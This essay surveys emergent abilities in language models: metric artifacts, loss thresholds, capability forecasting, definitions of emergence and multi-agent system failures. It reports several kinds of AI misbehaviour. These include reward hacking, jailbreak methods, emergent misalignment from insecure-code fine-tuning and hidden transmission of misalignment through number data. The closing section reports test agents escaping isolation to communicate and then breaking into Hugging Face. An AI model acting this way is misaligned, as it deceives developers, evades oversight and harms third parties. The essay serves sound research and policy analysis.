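In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replies to the sceptics by arguing that exact match measures what people actually want for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei thinks it would be arbitrary to give 37 credit for being closer than −2.591. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2,724 when asked for the sum of 4,237 and 5,487. The correct answer is 9,724, so the model is wrong by 7,000, but edit distance counts only a single token error. Havlík similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task, as well as about its mathematical form.

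Schaeffer and colleagues can accept most of this. They concede that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they do not ask anyone to stop using exact match. Their claim is about what caused a curve's shape. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) has an analogy that helps separate the two issues. As an athlete trains, the height of their jump increases steadily, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty over a short period. The steady gain in height explains the sudden success, but the athlete can still clear a hurdle that was out of reach a month earlier.

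The post is less reassuring about harder tasks. Much reasoning requires a long series of steps that must all be correct, so success will often look all-or-nothing, like clearing a hurdle. A coach can track progress toward clearing a hurdle by measuring the height of a jump, but people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it, which leaves them with no way to measure progress before then.

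### Metrics chosen after the fact

CSET observes that researchers developed the metrics that show smooth improvement only after they had seen the jumps. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant asked which rescaling a forecaster should have picked without hindsight. The worry is reasonable, because any rising curve becomes a straight line under some rescaling. Researchers who are free to search for a metric that removes a jump will find one, so finding one reveals little about the model.

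Another participant replied that partial credit is hardly contrived, and that people may have neglected it only because schools rarely grade students that way. The Brier score dates from 1950, and BIG-Bench already included it. The same participant predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show gradual progress on most benchmarks. This is the right kind of test because it fixes the metrics in advance. A sceptic in the thread later asked what the rescaled metrics had successfully predicted in the intervening two and a half years.

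The timing of an alternative metric matters much more for forecasting jumps in performance than for explaining them. If rescoring the same outputs with a sensible metric removes a jump, the jump depended on the original metric, no matter when researchers thought of the alternative.

### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues challenge Premise 1 most directly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each after about every 43 billion tokens. They tested these copies on twelve benchmarks and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whatever the model's size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to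 improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems, GSM8K, in English and in Chinese.

The researchers therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A model does no better than random guessing unless its loss is below a threshold, and below that threshold its score rises as its loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, larger models reach lower loss, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, which could account for the curves that Wei and colleagues collected. Unlike the 2022 definition, this one covers an ability that appears partway through a single training run.

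To check for a metric effect, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability on the right option and the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but the researchers argue that this was not real progress on the exam. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A with complete confidence averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the model has stopped being overconfident.

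Du and colleagues make the same criticism of the LaMDA result. They had to guess how the scores were calculated, and they assumed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options. Blind guessing would then score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks in question, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. Most of the smooth curve would therefore come from models that could not do the task at all, and the ability would still have appeared only at the largest size. If the assumption is correct, this is a serious problem for the second test.

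Their evidence also has limits. The curve bends at a loss of 2.2, but scores then climb gradually, without the abrupt gain that Wei and colleagues described. They applied continuous metrics to only two of the four benchmarks, both of them multiple-choice. GSM8K uses exact match on problems with several steps, so the p-to-the-L effect could still explain the flat part of its curve. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level. Berti and colleagues also cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found that two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities.

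### Other jumps under continuous metrics

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Several other results suggest that the metric is not the whole explanation. Wei points to a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself bends sharply. On other tasks Wei mentions, scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. The formula cannot produce that initial fall from steady improvement, because p to the power L rises whenever p does.

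Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts in them, even after training on each one thousands of times. Memorisation rose abruptly as either this share or model size increased, and the change appeared in loss, which is a continuous metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

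According to Berti and colleagues, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting numbers. On tasks such as addition, the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that did not. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused this split, the paper also scored each model by its highest loss on any single token, which is a continuous metric, and the two groups remained. The share of successful runs grew smoothly with model size. A comparison of one model per size can therefore show a jump even under a continuous metric.

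Sun and Wang (2025) analysed far more models, 1,186 on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found that none of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. But the models came from many developers and had different designs and training data. If performance jumped at a different size in each model family, pooling the families would make the overall improvement look gradual.

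## Whether jumps can be predicted in advance

Whether a model's score changes abruptly is a separate question from whether anyone predicted the change. A score can jump at a point its developer forecast, just as water boils at a known temperature, or rise smoothly to a level that nobody expected. Regulation depends more on the forecast than on the shape of the curve, because a smooth curve is little help to a regulator who sees it only afterwards. A duty to test for dangerous abilities before release works best if someone knows roughly which abilities to expect and when.

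People use "predictable" to mean three things that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is fitting a curve to existing scores. Forecasting how the next, larger model will do on an existing test is harder, because curves that agree on the known points can diverge beyond them. The hardest is foreseeing which abilities will matter, including ones that nobody has written a test for.

### Why test scores are harder to forecast than loss

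Developers can forecast loss quite accurately, and scores on multiple-choice tests are calculated from the same kind of probabilities as loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage of that calculation where predictability is lost. They ran five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result at every stage, from probabilities to final score, tracked training compute across the models in a family.

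Calculating a multiple-choice score starts with the probability that the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, the logarithm of this probability correlated with compute at above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. After this step, the correlation was that high on only about 40% of the questions. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

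Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because a forecaster has to know how probability will move among the wrong options as well as how much the right one will gain. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. If the other three get 20% each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 50%, it answers incorrectly. Larger models tended to give more probability to both the right and wrong options, and for any given probability on the right option, the amount on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

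Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. So a continuous metric may remove a jump from a curve and still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters could model each wrong option on each question separately, but they did not test this. Their study identifies one reason forecasts fail, and it covers only multiple-choice tests.

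### How often a usable trend exists

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose results had seemed encouraging. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply. Only the last pattern resembles a scale jump, so a tester who looks only for jumps would miss most of the ways a forecast can go wrong.

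This test measured how well a line fit scores that were already known. A forecaster using the same kind of line on the same tasks could hardly have done better than 39%, and might have done worse.

The figure also depends on how the experiments are set up. When the researchers compared results on ten of the tasks with another group's, three showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, one group's scores moved up and down while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's scores showed no trend because its models had losses too close together.

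Two of the same researchers returned to the problem with new colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026). They still cite the 39% result and describe attempts to forecast task scores as mixed, but they trace much of the unreliability of scaling laws for loss to poor tuning of small models. Tuning means choosing the settings for training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. The researchers fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. They could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. One appeared at 64 combinations, but it became accurate only at 256.

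That makes loss easier to forecast from experiments that use little compute, though small errors still compound over longer extrapolations. To get from loss to abilities, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss. A developer can use this to choose between two designs, but not to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached.

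### Forecasting a jump from models that still fail

Jumps are hardest to forecast on tasks where every existing model is guessing, because extending a flat line predicts more guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning made the jump appear in weaker models, and with more examples it appeared in even weaker ones.

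They described the jump with a line that is flat and then bends:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises as loss falls, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. If B is 25%, A is 100 points per unit of loss and E is 2.0, a model with a loss of 2.2 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.9 scores 35%. The researchers fine-tuned models on different amounts of data, D, and found that E followed the curve E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. They extended this curve back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

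They tested the method on copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, saved at different points during training. They fitted the curve to copies of the model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecast against copies of the models with 7 and 13 billion. A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 units of the true loss. The table shows how much more compute went into training the earliest successful larger model than the best model needed for the forecast.

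| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense | 1.9 times |

These distances are short compared with the gap between GPT-3's two largest models, which was about thirteenfold and which the method would not have covered. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with an OpenAI forecast that worked across a thousandfold increase in compute, but that forecast was for an ability that small models already showed to some degree.

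The test also favoured the method, because the larger models already existed and the researchers chose four benchmarks on which they knew a jump had occurred. The test therefore did not measure how often the method would predict a jump that did not occur. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

They also tested the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.16%. The method predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so the prediction can't be checked. That point was only about 0.15 units of loss beyond the 70-billion model, so a forecast at that scale could meet the 0.1 standard and still be wrong about the necessary size by a factor of two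 or more.

Berti and colleagues list several other approaches. One, called PassUntil, has a small model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, which can reveal a tiny success rate where an ordinary test would record zero. Others forecast loss from compute and then the score from loss, or use an easier task as a proxy. All of them require someone to specify the task first. Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task, so a developer using it to forecast a dangerous ability would have to train a model to have that ability.

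### Training runs that turn out differently

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that training runs of the same size can split into successes and failures. Even a curve that perfectly describes the typical model may therefore not predict the result for a developer, who usually trains only one. A forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run will score.

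In the addition experiments, no model below a certain size succeeded. Some runs began to succeed quite suddenly once the network had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, but most runs of that size still failed. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen the jump at a larger size and concluded that the ability needed a much larger network than it did.

Training a language model from scratch eighty times costs too much, so the researchers approximated this with two small open models, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random numbers eighty times, and trained each resulting copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the smaller model fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected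 from guessing. Copies of the larger model consistently scored around or above 25%. Nobody knows how large these differences are in frontier models, for which even a second training run would be very expensive.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

The studies so far relate ability to the loss or compute of a model's initial training, called pretraining. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on this stage for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore differ greatly in ability, and a forecast based on pretraining alone would miss the difference.

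Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on finding out whether this stage is predictable too. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted its success rate on 1,000 similar problems, which they had kept out of training, with an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

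R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. With B equal to 2, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid. Most of the improvement then comes within a ninefold increase in compute, which would look like a jump on many charts. Such a rise can still be forecast. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours predicted the score at 45,000.

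A forecast like this could warn a developer before a run ends, but only once the run has started. The ceiling also depended on details of the method. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better early on ended up worse. The forecasts are for problems of the same kind as the training problems. In runs that used few problems per training step, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the score being forecast kept rising. Khatri and colleagues leave open how pretraining, model size and reinforcement learning combine, and they list agents that act over many steps as future work.

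*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports forecasts over a hundredfold increase in compute. The forecasts were for agents trained from scratch in environments such as the survival game Craftax, so the result may not carry over to language models. An adapted form of Elo, the chess rating system, was much easier to forecast than the agents' average reward, so the choice of metric helped with prediction as well as with explaining a curve afterwards.

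### Gains after training

A model can also become more capable in practice after its developer finishes training it. Users find better prompts, and companies fine-tune the model, let it reason for longer or connect it to a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* defines as the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of its state. According to the textbook, learning while a model is in use has a growing role in a field that used to concentrate on training. The guiding software that raised a score from zero to nearly perfect in the ARC-AGI-3 results was a harness.

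The fine-tuning experiments are further evidence. Some OpenLLaMA models that performed at chance when Snell and colleagues prompted them did better after fine-tuning, often on only a few hundred examples. The researchers do not know whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or sped up the learning of a new one. The distinction matters for a theory of emergence, but less for safety, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can get the same result with little effort.

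For this reason, a test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. If a model writes a working exploit once, under conditions that rule out copying and luck, it can write exploits. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, too little reasoning time or the wrong tools. In the MMLU experiment, some models scored near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. A tester who saw only the score might have concluded that they knew nothing about the subjects.

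Testers can also miss a rare ability by chance. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3%. That may be reassuring for a task people rarely try, but it would allow up to about 30,000 successes in a million attempts.

Evidence that a model has an ability can also mislead. The model may have seen the test questions during training, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of one model family whose results were out of line with the others. On GSM8K, a model that always gave the most common answer in the training set would get 2.6% right without doing any mathematics. Testers can check for these errors by using new questions and comparing the score with guessing. But when a model fails a test, they can't check all the prompts and tools that people might invent later. A careful report of a failure therefore includes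 the model, settings and tools used, and the number of attempts the model had.

### The record of human forecasts

People also forecast AI progress by judgement, usually for a given date rather than a given amount of compute, so they have to estimate both how fast developers will scale up and what that scale will achieve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

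Todd forecast in August 2025 that the best model's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 23% by the end of 2026. That was also well above the average forecast, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. Models reached that level in April 2026.

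Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%, but is easy to read as a gain of two points. Starting from 2%, five gains of two points lead to 12%, while five doublings lead to 64%. A regular trend can surprise people this way without any scale jump.

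The record is limited because Todd's own forecasts were among those Todd scored, and the scores cover one period of unusually fast progress. The questions also overlap, since faster progress in general would make most of the forecasts too low at once. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and events moved at 70 to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Correcting every future forecast upward by a fixed amount would be a mistake, but a regulator who relied on the median forecast in 2025 would have prepared too late.

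Mathematical research was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

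Todd had underestimated how fast models would improve on FrontierMath, and had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have shown how wide that gap would be.

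## Emergence as unprogrammed behaviour and as a property of whole systems

People often call an AI behaviour emergent because nobody planned it, or because it appears only when several parts work together. A behaviour can be emergent in either sense without a jump in any score. Small models can show both kinds of emergent behaviour, and software that contains no model can show the second.

### A definition and its replacement

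World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a scientific review of advanced AI. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), defines emergent behaviour in its glossary as the ability of AI systems to act in ways "not explicitly programmed or intended by their developers or users". This definition does not depend on scale, abruptness or surprise.

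In ordinary English, "not programmed or intended" means neither programmed nor intended, so a behaviour has to meet both conditions. If either condition were enough, everything a model learns would be emergent, because the same glossary defines machine learning as learning "without being explicitly programmed". That would include correct French from a model that its developer trained to translate French.

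On the stricter interpretation, whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on whether anyone intended it. The word "programmed" rarely matters, because developers program little of what a trained model does.

The next edition dropped the entry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define "emergent capabilities" instead, as abilities that "arise unexpectedly during training" and that even someone who knew every detail of the setup would struggle to foresee. This is a different concept. The old entry asked whether anyone wanted the behaviour, while the new one asks whether anyone could have predicted the capability. It is closer to a scale jump, but it doesn't require an abrupt gain or a comparison between models of different sizes. The two entries give different answers in some ordinary cases:

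| Case | Emergent under the 2025 entry? | Emergent under the 2026 entry? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model to prove theorems, and it succeeds years before anyone expected | No, because the developer intended it | Yes |
| A chatbot flatters its users, as its developer feared from experience with earlier models | Yes | No, because it is a predictable tendency |
| A model writes working exploits only when a company connects it to a tool that runs code | Yes, if neither developers nor users intended it | No, because the ability did not arise in training |

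The last case is not a rare exception, since better prompts, tools and longer reasoning often make a finished model more capable.

### Whose intention counts

The 2025 entry mentions developers and users but not deployers. The same glossary defines misalignment more broadly, as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Those intentions may be those of developers, operators (roughly, deployers), users, particular communities or society as a whole. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model might also count as a user of that model, but the glossary doesn't specify.

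The choice matters whenever these groups want different things. Some customers try to jailbreak a chatbot, that is, to get it to produce content it would normally refuse. The 2025 edition lists several methods that once worked, such as hiding the request inside unfinished code or making it in Swahili, which is less common in training data. A customer who gets bomb-making instructions from the bank's chatbot this way intended the result, but the developer and the bank did not. Read strictly, the definition excludes this case because a user intended the behaviour. That is awkward for a safety report, since the developer and the bank have to prevent such behaviour.

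The bank might also adjust its chatbot to steer customers towards expensive loans. The bank intends this behaviour, but the model's developer may not know about it, and customers would object if they knew. A behaviour can also be unintended but fully expected. For example, nobody intends the chatbot to invent an overdraft fee, but language models are well known for making things up.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) combine the two ideas in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they use "emergent" for strategies that a system's designers neither encoded nor anticipated. The invented fee would not qualify, because the designers could have anticipated it. They also point out that an unexpected strategy can still be acceptable. A developer would welcome a model finding a shorter proof than the one the developer had in mind.

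Training can also reward a behaviour that nobody wants. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model learns to write programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers. This is called reward hacking, and OpenAI describes it as "a common problem in training and evaluations". The training records would show that the reward favoured this behaviour, even though the developer wanted programs that work. The developer's plans would record that aim, so they are better evidence of whether the behaviour was intended than the reward is.

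A claim that a system's behaviour was unintended can be checked only if someone wrote down beforehand what was intended. Without that record, a company can decide afterwards that impressive behaviour was intended and embarrassing behaviour was not. The claim also has to specify a party and a document, for example that a bank's written specification for its chatbot excluded investment advice.

### Emergence in systems engineering

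Engineers who build aircraft, power stations and other complicated systems use "emergent" without implying surprise. The 2023 edition of their main international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a stated behaviour or meaning which the individual parts do not. For example, an aircraft can fly, but its wings, engines and fuel cannot fly separately. On this view, engineers build systems for their emergent behaviour, and unwanted emergent behaviour is a side effect of the same arrangement.

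The standard therefore treats joining the parts as a separate task. Engineers integrate the parts, verify that the resulting system meets its requirements, and validate that it does what its users want in the setting where they will use it. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements were wrong.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, applies this idea to accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of a system and not of its components. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by counting how often it opens when it should. But whether the valve is safe depends on what flows through it, what it is connected to, and what happens in the rest of the plant when it opens, so the engineer cannot determine its safety by examining the valve alone.

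One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Engineers knew that the sensors in the spacecraft's legs could produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during descent. The programmers understood a signal from the legs to mean that the craft had landed, and the software treated it that way. The lander was most probably lost because the software shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres above the ground, even though neither the legs nor the software had broken down.

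Component tests are still useful. A test of a language model alone can show that it writes working exploits, which makes it dangerous in many different systems. Leveson's argument is against inferring that a system is safe because its parts passed their tests.

### Two parts that pass and a system that fails

Suppose a bank connects an AI agent (a model that can take actions) to a payment service. The agent collects payment requests from customers and forwards them. If it receives no confirmation within 5 seconds, it treats the request as lost and sends it once more. The payment service carries out every valid request it receives and confirms each one within 8 seconds, as long as it gets no more than 100 requests per second.

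One team tests the agent with two simulated payment services, one that confirms after one second and one that loses the first request. The agent passes both tests, and the customer's payment goes through exactly once in each. A second team sends the payment service up to 100 requests per second. The service also passes, making each payment once and confirming it on time.

Once the bank connects the agent and the service, any confirmation that takes between 5 and 8 seconds causes a double payment. A customer who wanted to pay £500 pays £1,000. The agent cannot move money by itself, and the service never carries out one request twice, so the fault arises only when the two are combined.

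The problem gets worse when the service is busy. Suppose customers make 60 payments per second, well within the service's capacity of 100, and a brief network problem pushes the waiting time above 5 seconds. The agent then sends every request twice, so the service receives 120 requests per second and its queue grows by 20 every second. The waiting time keeps rising even after the network recovers. Until customers make fewer than 50 payments per second, the queue does not shrink and nearly everyone pays twice.

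Not every problem in a combined system is emergent in this sense. If two parts in a chain each lose one message in a hundred, the chain loses about two in a hundred. This loss is the sum of two faults, and each part's team could have measured its own fault separately.

Anyone who read both specifications together could also have easily predicted the double payment. A system-level property can be obvious, but its discovery often depends on whether somebody has the job of looking at the whole system. Leveson developed a method for doing this, systems-theoretic process analysis. Bengio and colleagues include it in their glossary as a way to find accidents caused by interactions between parts, people and conditions. Analysts take each command in a system and ask how it could cause harm if it were missing, given at the wrong moment, or continued for too long. They would find a repeated payment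 instruction early. The usual remedy is to give every payment a reference number so that the service can ignore repeats.

### Groups of AI agents

The parts of a system can be AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define a behaviour of an entity made of interacting parts as emergent if it is "not exhibited by any of those parts when viewed individually". They exclude mere accumulations, such as the lost messages above. They also contrast their usage, which concerns changes in the number of agents, with that of Wei and colleagues, which concerns changes in the number of parameters in a model.

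A behaviour that an agent learns because other agents are present does not qualify either. Suppose a trading agent learns to bluff by competing with others that bluff. It will probably still bluff when tested alone, so the behaviour is a property of the agent. Hammond and colleagues treat such cases separately, as results of selection pressure.

They divide what remains into capabilities and goals. As an example of a capability, they suggest that three systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals, could together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Reinforcement learning provides a real but harmless precedent. An "actor" that chooses actions without looking ahead can be combined with a "critic" that only estimates how promising each situation is, and the pair can plan for the long term.

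Goals are harder to define. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to something when that helps predict its behaviour. Saying that a termite colony wants to build a mound predicts what the colony will do, though it may be pointless to say the same of a single termite. Their hypothetical AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or removes content that users dislike, but together they gradually shift the political views of the user population. When they published in February 2025, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, let alone one that posed an obvious risk.

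*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a similar but stricter definition. It requires that nobody could deduce or explain the behaviour of the whole from that of the single components. The double payment meets this condition only if "single" means that each component is considered on its own, because a reader could find the problem by comparing the two specifications but not by reading either one alone.

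Darius and colleagues use Jochen Fromm's classification of emergence, which depends mainly on whether the whole influences its parts in return. Fromm's "weak" and "strong" categories differ from the philosophical categories of the same names.

| Type | Influence of the whole on its parts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I, nominal | None | A mechanical clock that shows the time (intended); waves on water (unintended) |
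| II, weak | A feedback loop, which is stable if reinforcing and restraining effects balance, and otherwise unstable | A nuclear chain reaction (unstable) |
| III, multiple | Many feedback loops, or parts that adapt | The evolution of zebras' coats; opinion bubbles on social media |
| IV, strong | Entirely new systems on several levels | Life; culture |

Language models trained on web text can show both forms of type II. If people correct the errors in text that models add to the web, the quality of the web and of later models can hold steady. If developers instead train new models on the uncorrected errors, each generation of models may add more errors to the next generation's training data.

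For type III, Darius and colleagues cite an experiment by Larooij and Törnberg, who built a small social network populated only by AI agents. The network had no algorithm to recommend posts, but the agents still formed opposing echo chambers. A test of one agent could not have shown this, since an echo chamber needs more than one member.

The study sets aside the unintended cases of type I because their parts, such as water molecules, do not actively interact. But it also counts faults in technical systems among these cases, and a company that deploys AI cannot ignore such faults. The double payment is type I because it involves no feedback from the whole to its parts, and it happened even though both components had passed their tests. Only the growing queue is an unstable loop of type II.

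### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues introduced the term "emergent misalignment" for a side effect of fine-tuning. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned well-behaved models on examples of an assistant replying with insecure code. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also responded to general prompts in toxic and problematic ways. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

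Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough to produce the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code with an educational purpose did not change either, so the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves. The apparent reason for writing the code seems to matter.

The name does not fit the reading of emergence as a jump that comes with scale. Fine-tuning leaves a model's size unchanged, and a stronger effect in two models does not establish a threshold. The choice of metric is also unlikely to explain the difference between the datasets if the researchers graded all the models by the same rule.

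"Unprogrammed behaviour" fits much better, in the narrower sense of "unintended", because the training examples were about code and the change went far beyond code. But whether the behaviour is unintended depends on who trains the model and when. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that researchers later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code because they wanted a misaligned model, so this time the broad bad behaviour was intended.

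They then had this model generate sequences of numbers, and removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or the American emergency number 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A company that inspected those sequences would have seen only harmless numbers, so it would not have intended the misalignment.

Emergent misalignment appears in a single model run alone, so it is not a system-level property of a product. No single training example teaches general hostility, but that does not make the misalignment a system-level property, because training examples are not parts of the finished system. If they counted as parts, everything a model learns from more than one example would be emergent.

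The two glossary entries also differ on this case. The 2025 entry covers it because the developers did not intend the behaviour. The 2026 entry is about capabilities, and a model that starts to give toxic answers has probably not gained one. It could already produce such text, and fine-tuning made it more likely to. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* supports this view, arguing that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If so, the toxic answers are an old tendency returning rather than a new behaviour.

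A company that fine-tunes a model would miss the change if it tested only the task it trained the model on. A short general test could also miss it if hostile answers were rare.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

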